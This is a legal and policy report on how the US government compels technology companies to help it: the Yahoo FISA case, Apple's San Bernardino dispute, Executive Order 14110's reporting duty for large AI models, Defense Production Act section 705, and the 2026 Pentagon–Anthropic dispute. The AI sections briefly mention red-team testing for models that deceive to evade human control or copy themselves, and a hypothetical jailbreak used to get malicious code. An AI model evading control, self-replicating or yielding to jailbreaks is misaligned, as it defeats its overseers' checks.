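Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues, described a related attack called Logjam, which forced connections down to an export-grade version of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that 7 per cent of the million most popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable.

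FREAK exploited old settings that existed only because export rules had required weak keys. An attacker in 2015 could use them against Americans, whom the rules had never been meant to affect. The regulators were only partly responsible, because the attack also relied on programming errors in browsers, and administrators had had 15 years to switch off the settings. By 2014 Inman was as worried about badly protected commercial computers as Hellman had been in the 1970s, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had the decision to make again, he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's.

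## Court orders to Yahoo and Apple, 2007 to 2016

After the encryption controls ended, American companies could build strong encryption into ordinary products, and they stored more of their customers' messages. Investigators who wanted to read a suspect's e-mail or open a suspect's phone often needed the company's help. Most companies complied with legal demands, but Yahoo and Apple each made the government argue its case before a judge. Yahoo lost in a secret proceeding in 2008, and Apple's dispute ended in 2016 without a decision.

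### The directives to Yahoo

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. It let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve surveillance of people "reasonably believed" to be outside the United States, for up to a year at a time and without a warrant for each target. They could then send directives telling the companies that carried those people's messages to help.

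Yahoo received its directives on 8 November 2007. According to Olsen's *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a sworn statement by a Justice Department official on the case, they required the company to supply at once "all information, facilities, and assistance necessary" for the surveillance. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, replied the same day that it would do nothing without a court order. His letter, attached to Olsen's statement, gave four reasons:

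- The surveillance could sweep in Americans who lived abroad or wrote to foreigners, which might violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.
- A court would review only part of the government's paperwork, only for clear error, and possibly months after the surveillance began.
- Foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, when in Yahoo's view it should be the main one.
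- The Act protected companies from lawsuits but expired in February 2008, while a directive could last a year.

Zwillinger proposed in the letter that the two sides agree on a timetable for their legal arguments. Customers were already suing telephone companies over earlier warrantless surveillance, and a court order would protect Yahoo from similar claims. A company can therefore have good reasons to want an order even when it expects to lose.

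The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, to compel Yahoo. On 25 April 2008 the court ruled that the directives were lawful and told Yahoo to comply immediately. Zwillinger could read a redacted copy of the 98-page opinion at the Justice Department, but officials forbade him to take notes on page 70, which covered the kinds of help Yahoo would have to give.

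### A fine that doubled every week

Yahoo appealed and said it would not start the surveillance until a judge had ruled on its request to suspend the order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) requested a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling each week, if Yahoo had still not complied 24 hours after the court refused to suspend the order. At the minimum rate, the fines would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks. By the end of the twelfth week, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the NZ Herald, they would have equaled Yahoo's entire 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion.

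Yahoo never paid any of these fines, and the court never held it in contempt. On 9 May the court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo (2014) reported that it began complying on 12 May, the day its lawyers formally received the refusal. The Justice Department later pointed out that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and still refused to comply. But because the fines doubled, no company could have kept refusing until the appeal ended in August.

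### The secret ruling

On 22 August 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, the appeals court for these cases, upheld the directives in *In re Directives*. The court did agree that Yahoo could make arguments based on its customers' rights, a point that matters to other companies. People normally cannot sue over someone else's rights, but the Act let a company challenge the "legality" of a directive, and the judges read this to include such arguments.

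The court then held that the government needed no warrant. It relied on Supreme Court cases that allowed warrantless searches, such as drug tests of school athletes, for special needs beyond ordinary policing. The court reasoned that foreign intelligence was such a need and that the delay of getting warrants would hinder it. The surveillance still had to be reasonable, and the judges found that several safeguards made it so. Before the government could target an American abroad, for example, the Attorney General had to find probable cause to believe that the person was a foreign power's agent.

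The judges faulted Yahoo for offering no evidence of actual harm or of a serious risk of error. But the government had disclosed some of the safeguards only to the court, so Yahoo's lawyers had to argue that the safeguards were inadequate without seeing all of them. The court stressed that it was ruling on the Act as officials had applied it to Yahoo, and was not endorsing "broad-based, indiscriminate executive power".

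A redacted version appeared in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. In June 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, Yahoo asked the court to publish the records. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo* describes the long argument over redactions that followed. On 11 September 2014 Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages, and the government published its own account of the case. ODNI (2014) emphasised that the law had since added safeguards, including court approval before officials could target an American abroad. The contempt motion had been due to stay classified until 2033.

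The ruling had affected other companies much earlier. With the court's permission, officials showed them papers from the case to persuade them to hand over customers' data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

### What the FBI wanted from Apple

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Police shot both dead and later recovered Farook's work iPhone 5C. The FBI had a search warrant, and Farook's employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search. But agents did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

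Apple had already given investigators the phone's older backups from its servers. For the rest, the FBI needed to guess the passcode, and three features of the phone's software stood in the way. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), which told Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance" that would

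1. bypass or disable the automatic erasure,
2. let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of typing them on the screen, and
3. remove the delays that the software added between wrong guesses.

The order suggested that Apple write a special version of the phone's operating system to do this. The software would run in temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and be tied to the phone's unique identifier so that it worked on no other phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own premises while agents sent passcode guesses remotely. It could also propose another method or object that the work was too burdensome.

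The FBI couldn't write the software itself because an iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. With the obstacles gone, the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit ones in about 22 hours, since the phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check each guess.

### The test from 1977

The judge's authority came from the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789. It lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", as long as the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" (Lowell Milken Institute, *28 U.S. Code § 1651*, 2016). A court can use the Act to make its other orders work, such as a search warrant that agents cannot carry out alone, but the Act gives it no new subjects to rule on.

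How far a court can conscript a bystander depends mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co*, decided in 1977. The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business in Manhattan and wanted to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. A judge ordered the telephone company to help at the government's expense. The company refused to provide the spare lines that agents needed to do this unobtrusively. Five of the nine justices ruled against it, for three reasons:

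- **Connection.** The company was not too far removed from the case, because the suspects were using its lines to commit the crime. It was also a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
- **Burden.** The work was easy and paid for. The company used the same kind of device itself, for purposes such as checking bills and detecting fraud.
- **Necessity.** The FBI had no other practical way to do what the judge had authorised.

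The Court warned that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens. It did not say how much weight each factor carries, which left Apple and the government plenty of room to disagree.

### Apple's objections and the government's replies

On the question of connection, Apple (2016) argued that it neither owned nor held the phone, and had no more to do with it than General Motors has with a company car that a fraudster drives to work. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016) answered that a car maker does not keep control of the car, but Apple licensed the phone's software to its users, continued to update it and had made sure that nobody else could change it. This was the government's best answer, because Apple's own design had made its help indispensable. However, the telephone company in the 1977 case was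 running a service that the suspects were still using, whereas Apple had sold the phone to someone else years before.

The dispute over the burden on Apple was partly about how to measure it. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write and test the software. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple had about 100,000 employees. Apple was more concerned about later orders, since other investigators had many locked phones waiting. If Apple kept the software, it would have to guard a tool that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal, and if it destroyed the software, it would have to build it again for the next order. The government replied that the order covered one phone and that Apple could keep the code on its own premises. That was true of this order, but a ruling for the government would have invited more applications, and judges would have had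 trouble justifying a different result for a second phone.

On necessity, Apple said the government had not shown that it had tried everything else, including help from other agencies. It also blamed the FBI for having the county reset the password to Farook's online account, which prevented a new automatic backup. Prosecutors said that a backup would have been incomplete and that only Apple could open the phone.

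Apple also relied on a 1994 law that required telephone carriers to build networks that police could tap, but exempted companies that provide information services. Apple argued that a judge could not use the All Writs Act, a statute from 1789, to impose a duty that Congress had chosen to leave out of the 1994 law. The government read the exemption narrowly and said the All Writs Act existed to fill such gaps. Apple's constitutional arguments included a claim of compelled speech, based on rulings that treated code as speech. Prosecutors replied that the software would be purely functional and that the public would never see it.

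In a footnote to its reply, the government also warned that it might seek Apple's source code and signing key if Apple didn't want to do the work itself. Prosecutors had not asked for these because they thought Apple would find that less acceptable. They cited the case of Lavabit, a small e-mail provider that a court held in contempt in 2013 for failing to surrender its encryption keys. The appeals court upheld that finding without deciding whether the demand was lawful, because Lavabit had not raised its main objections in time. Apple's signing key would have let the government create software that any iPhone would accept, not only Farook's.

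### The Brooklyn ruling and the withdrawal

On 29 February 2016, two weeks after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, rejected a similar request. It concerned a drug suspect's iPhone with an older operating system, from which Apple could extract data without writing new software. Apple had helped with many such phones. In Orenstein's case the Justice Department had counted about 70 earlier orders, and the ACLU later confirmed 63 cases in which the government had sought an order against Apple or Google.

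Orenstein held that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if Congress has considered giving the government the power and declined to do so. Otherwise, he reasoned, officials could get from a judge what they had failed to get from lawmakers. He added that even if such an order were allowed, all three factors from 1977 favored Apple. His ruling was especially awkward for the government because it had asked Apple to do much less work than in San Bernardino. But a magistrate's decision does not bind other judges, so Pym was free to disagree.

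On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it said that the attempt had succeeded and that it no longer needed Apple (Choi, 2017). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, so the judge never ruled on them. In April prosecutors also dropped their appeal in Brooklyn after someone gave them the passcode to the phone in that case.

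The withdrawal followed from the test, because the government could no longer say that Apple's help was necessary. It also spared the department a possible defeat, although that doesn't show officials planned it. The department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an FBI technical unit had approached its outside contractors only shortly before the application to Pym, and that one of them was already close to a solution. The claim that only Apple could help was therefore wrong, even if the prosecutors believed it.

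### From users' data to AI developers

Both powers depend on a particular investigation. A FISA directive must serve the surveillance of foreign targets, and an order under the All Writs Act must help a court carry out something already within its jurisdiction. Either can force a company to explain or even change part of its product, but only as far as the task requires. Neither fits an official who only wants to know how well a model writes malicious software, because there are no target's messages to collect and no warrant to carry out. If investigators suspected the developer of a crime, they would use a subpoena or search warrant instead.

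AI developers already receive demands for information about their users. The internet-law centre Stanford CIS (2025) discussed a warrant that required OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. In a later case, the FBI already knew who the suspect was and obtained a warrant for his xAI account. Stanford CIS (2026) treated this as further evidence that federal investigators get a warrant when they want such data. A developer that refused to help carry out such a warrant would find it harder than Apple did to argue that it was too remote from the case, because it runs the service and stores the conversations itself.

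In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that can receive directives under Section 702 of FISA, the successor to the provision used against Yahoo. Section 702 applied to "electronic communication service providers", and the secret courts had ruled that one company fell outside that definition. The New York Times reported that the company was a data centre, according to the EFF. Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may be used to do so, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), published by ZwillGen, the law firm of Yahoo's former lawyer, described an earlier draft of the change as an attempt to overrule the secret courts.

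The Office of the Attorney General (2024) called the change technical, and the Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of provider in the court case. Critics doubted the promise would hold. The Brennan Center and other groups wrote that, on its face, the definition covered almost any American business. Goitein (2026), who works at the centre, told Congress that it reached a "dizzying range" of companies.

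On that reading, the new definition would cover AI developers too, though a company that stores chatbot conversations may well have fitted the older one. But the critics were concerned about access to people's messages, and no prominent legal writer appears to have argued that the new definition or the All Writs Act would let officials demand a developer's capability tests. The argument would be weak, since the 2024 change affected which companies must help with surveillance and left its purpose unchanged. Suppose the NSA is watching a foreign hacker who uses an American model. With a directive, the agency could obtain his conversations, including a jailbreak that worked and the code the model then wrote for him, but not the developer's own tests of how often that jailbreak succeeds.

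The statute is also temporary. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Expiry does not necessarily free a company from directives already received. The Protect America Act had expired more than two months before the first ruling against Yahoo, but the directives issued under it remained in force.

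## The 2023 order to report on large models

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the largest models. This was the first federal duty on AI developers to report about the models themselves. It lasted less than 15 months, but the statutory power behind it remained in force after the order ended.

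### What developers had to report

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers in their weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons such as pathogens, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its safeguards stopped users from using these abilities.

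A company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to keep the government informed about

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers,
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them, and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws, and what the company had done in response.

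The order asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-team testing. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run such tests in the meantime, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no results to report on that subject. Section 4.2 also did not let the Commerce Department stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

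Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models. The same section also covered foreigners who rent American cloud servers to train AI. For that part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for emergencies with a foreign source. That law was a poor fit for reports by American developers on their own work, so he used the DPA for those.

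### The thresholds in numbers

Before training a model, a developer cannot be sure what it will be able to do, but can calculate how much computing power the training will take. The order therefore based its interim thresholds on computing power. Developers had to report on a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single calculation such as an addition. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small model that specialises in genes or proteins could still be dangerous.

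A common rule of thumb for the computing power that training needs is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the word fragments that a model trains on. For each parameter, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. At about six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶).

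| Model | Release | Parameters × tokens | Training operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ | One-fifth |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Two-fifths |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | One-thirtieth |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Not published | About 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 times |

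The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models. The other two come from applying the formula to the companies' published numbers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the calculation includes only those 37 billion.

GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, was well below the threshold, and the reporting duty was aimed at its successors. Grok-3 would clearly have been covered, but xAI released it four weeks after the order ended. The biological threshold mattered sooner, because in 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the limit.

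The order set the threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations a second, on machines in a single data centre with network connections of more than 100 gigabits a second. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip at the time. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs often reach only about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

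### The survey and the quarterly rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to act. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from them.

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the survey into a routine. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), reporting would have worked as follows:

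1. Each January, April, July and October, a company would e-mail BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months.
2. BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. Follow-up questions would be due in seven days.
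4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, and could then stop.

The proposal covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of "company" included universities. A developer based entirely abroad would not have to report anything, however capable its models were.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that the machines be in one data centre. A company could have avoided meeting that condition by splitting its machines between two sites. BIS left biological models for a separate survey.

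BIS's most important change was to add a fourth subject for its questions, covering any "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities and risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed this as a requirement of the order, but the order has only the three subjects above. With the addition, BIS could have asked a developer almost anything about its models.

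The reporting burden was small for companies of this size. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to using computing power to decide who must report.

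BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump took office. He rescinded Biden's order on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the quarterly reports never began.

### Why computing power became a poor guide

Computing power was a reasonable stand-in for capability as long as developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. But developers also find ways to get the same performance with less computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the amount language models needed was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer could match it two years later with an eighth as many, and a fixed threshold would miss the newer model.

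Developers also began to use more computing power after training. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024, the day after BIS published its proposal. Models of this kind work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better on hard questions when they work for longer. The computing power used to produce these answers does not count towards a training threshold.

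DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on the day Trump revoked the order. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, although it had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 per cent of the threshold computing power to train. Even within one company, a stronger model can take less computing power to train than a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5.

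A threshold of this kind can still be useful for deciding whom to question. A developer knows the number before training starts and can hardly dispute it afterwards, whereas capability tests require a working model. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than questioning a company about a harmless one, which takes only a few weeks of staff time. The order partly addressed this risk by directing the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. But a threshold lowered to 10²⁴ would have covered many models that nobody worried about, as well as a model like DeepSeek-V3 if an American company had trained it.

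### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

BIS based both the survey and the proposed rule on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require people to file reports and keep records, inspect their "premises or property" and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

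Section 705 is broader than an ordinary power to require reports because it also allows inspections of property. BIS could therefore reasonably argue that it may send inspectors to see how a developer stores its model weights. Taking away a copy of the weights would be harder to justify as an inspection.

The statute also limits the power. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that had given CAISI its test results under a voluntary agreement could cite the second requirement to resist a request for the same results.

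Under the DPA, anyone who wilfully refuses to comply or wilfully breaks the section's confidentiality rule faces a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interests of national defence. This rule is better for a developer than an official's assurance, because Monsanto's property claim depended on a statutory guarantee.

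BIS has long used section 705 to survey whole industries on behalf of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others. The questionnaires usually cover employment, suppliers, finances, research and production capacity, and some include a few questions specific to the industry. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to learn what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

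BIS planned to treat the AI reports as another of these surveys. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise people for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS already had a number for its industry surveys and intended to use it for the AI reports, which would have avoided a separate approval.

### The 2021 request to chip companies

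BIS can also use the possibility of a section 705 order to press companies for voluntary answers. In September 2021, when a worldwide chip shortage was stopping car production lines, the Commerce Department published questions for companies that made or bought chips. It asked manufacturers for their stocks, backlogs, delivery times and the three largest customers for each leading product. Replies were voluntary and due by 8 November, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies did not cooperate, she would have to compel them. Officials mentioned the DPA as a way to do so.

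The questions alarmed manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which closely guard their customer lists. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC replied but withheld information about individual customers. More than 150 companies responded, and the department never issued a compulsory demand. In January 2022 it published combined results, which showed that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

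A statute backed this executive pressure, which made the threat credible, at least for companies with American operations. The department got a useful picture of the shortage within about two months. However, because the request was voluntary, companies could leave out what they most wanted to protect. AI developers would probably leave their most sensitive test results out of their answers to a similar request.

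### Can a defence-production law support safety reports?

Critics of the 2023 order objected to its legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden had based requirements for AI testing and reporting on a "Cold War–era law". The law's age is a weak objection, since Congress has renewed the DPA many times. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition of national defence until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. The paper is concerned with subsidies, but the same worry applies to reporting.

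On this view, Congress passed the DPA to ensure the country could produce what it needed for its defence, and Section 705 lets officials gather information for that purpose. A rule meant to reveal whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen looks much more like public-safety regulation, which Congress has not enacted for AI.

BIS's answer was that the reports would serve the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products, so officials needed to know

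- which American companies could supply advanced models,
- whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where an accident could kill people,
- whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and
- what dangerous abilities adversaries might exploit, so that officials could decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter them.

The first three fit easily within a study of the defence industry, since a military buyer would want the same information. The last fits less well, because almost any danger could justify spending on defence. But the DPA defines national defence to include homeland security, and a sentence of the definition that BIS did not quote adds the protection of critical infrastructure. A test of how well a model breaks into software is directly relevant to protecting infrastructure. A test on pathogens fits only under the broader category of homeland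 security.

The critics also argued that an industry survey normally covers a single point in time, whereas this rule would have required a few companies to keep reporting for as long as they built large models. Past surveys are therefore weaker support than BIS implied. The statute's wording helps BIS more, because Congress allowed the president to act "by regulation" and to require people to keep records, and both suggest continuing duties.

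Recent Supreme Court decisions would have given a developer two more arguments. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The government could have replied that section 705 expressly leaves the decision to the president's discretion, and that eight weeks of paperwork for at most 15 companies does not have vast economic and political significance.

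No company is known to have sued over the reporting duty, so no court ruled on it. The 2024 survey seems to have had a solid legal basis. A court would probably have upheld the quarterly rule for the three subjects in Biden's order, because an agency has to show little under *Morton Salt*, but the open-ended fourth subject was more vulnerable to challenge. Section 705 covers only the collection of information. Officials would have gone beyond it if they had used it to make developers run particular tests or adopt particular safeguards, because that would have been regulating the models.

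### Whether officials could use it again

The DPA is a temporary statute. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, but section 705 is not among them. If BIS had adopted its quarterly rule and Trump had kept it, notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the lapse, and developers could have argued that they no longer had to send them.

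Congress ended that lapse with an extension to 30 January 2026. The annual defence act then moved the date to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, in a stopgap spending bill, moved it to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House took up the Senate's version of the bill on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed it the next day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

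The Act was therefore in force at the beginning of December 2026, but was due to expire within days. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump had used it as recently as 22 October to support the oil industry. In early December, Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported Representative Joe Courtney's prediction that Congress would extend stopgap spending into March 2027. The same bill could extend the Act again, but only if Congress included a provision to do so.

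A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the statute for longer, to September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would restrict the president's power to put defence orders ahead of other work, a power that figured in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. It would not bring back the requirement to report on AI models.

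While the DPA is in force, BIS would not need a new executive order to question AI developers. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order on defence resources, and Trump's revocation of the AI order did not change that. The administration has so far preferred other methods, and its order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on voluntary testing. If any official has proposed using section 705 on AI again, the idea has attracted little notice. A one-time survey would be the easiest way to start, because BIS could reuse its questions from January 2024 and companies would have to answer them.

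## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop two limits on how the military could use them. No statute plainly allowed officials to order this, so they relied mainly on the department's position as a customer. When Anthropic refused, they designated it a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it shuts the supplier out of some federal contracts. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court documents use that name.)

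### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security users. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

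Anthropic safeguards the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and making customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts, so it has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy there. The military's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

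In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

### The deadline of 27 February

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 15 January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent the department detailed proposals for the two limits. Amodei also published a long essay that month warning of AI-enabled totalitarianism, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

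They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

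Anthropic made no comparable threat. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. On 26 February he announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

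Several agencies blocked Claude that day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, had e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

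### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that such control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

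The democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not a chief executive. The practical argument is that an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the telephone. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders could not be sure what it would do.

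Anthropic based its case on what Claude could and could not do. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency can lawfully buy location records from a data broker, and a model could search millions of them for patterns that no team of analysts would have time to find. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would therefore offer little protection against such surveillance.

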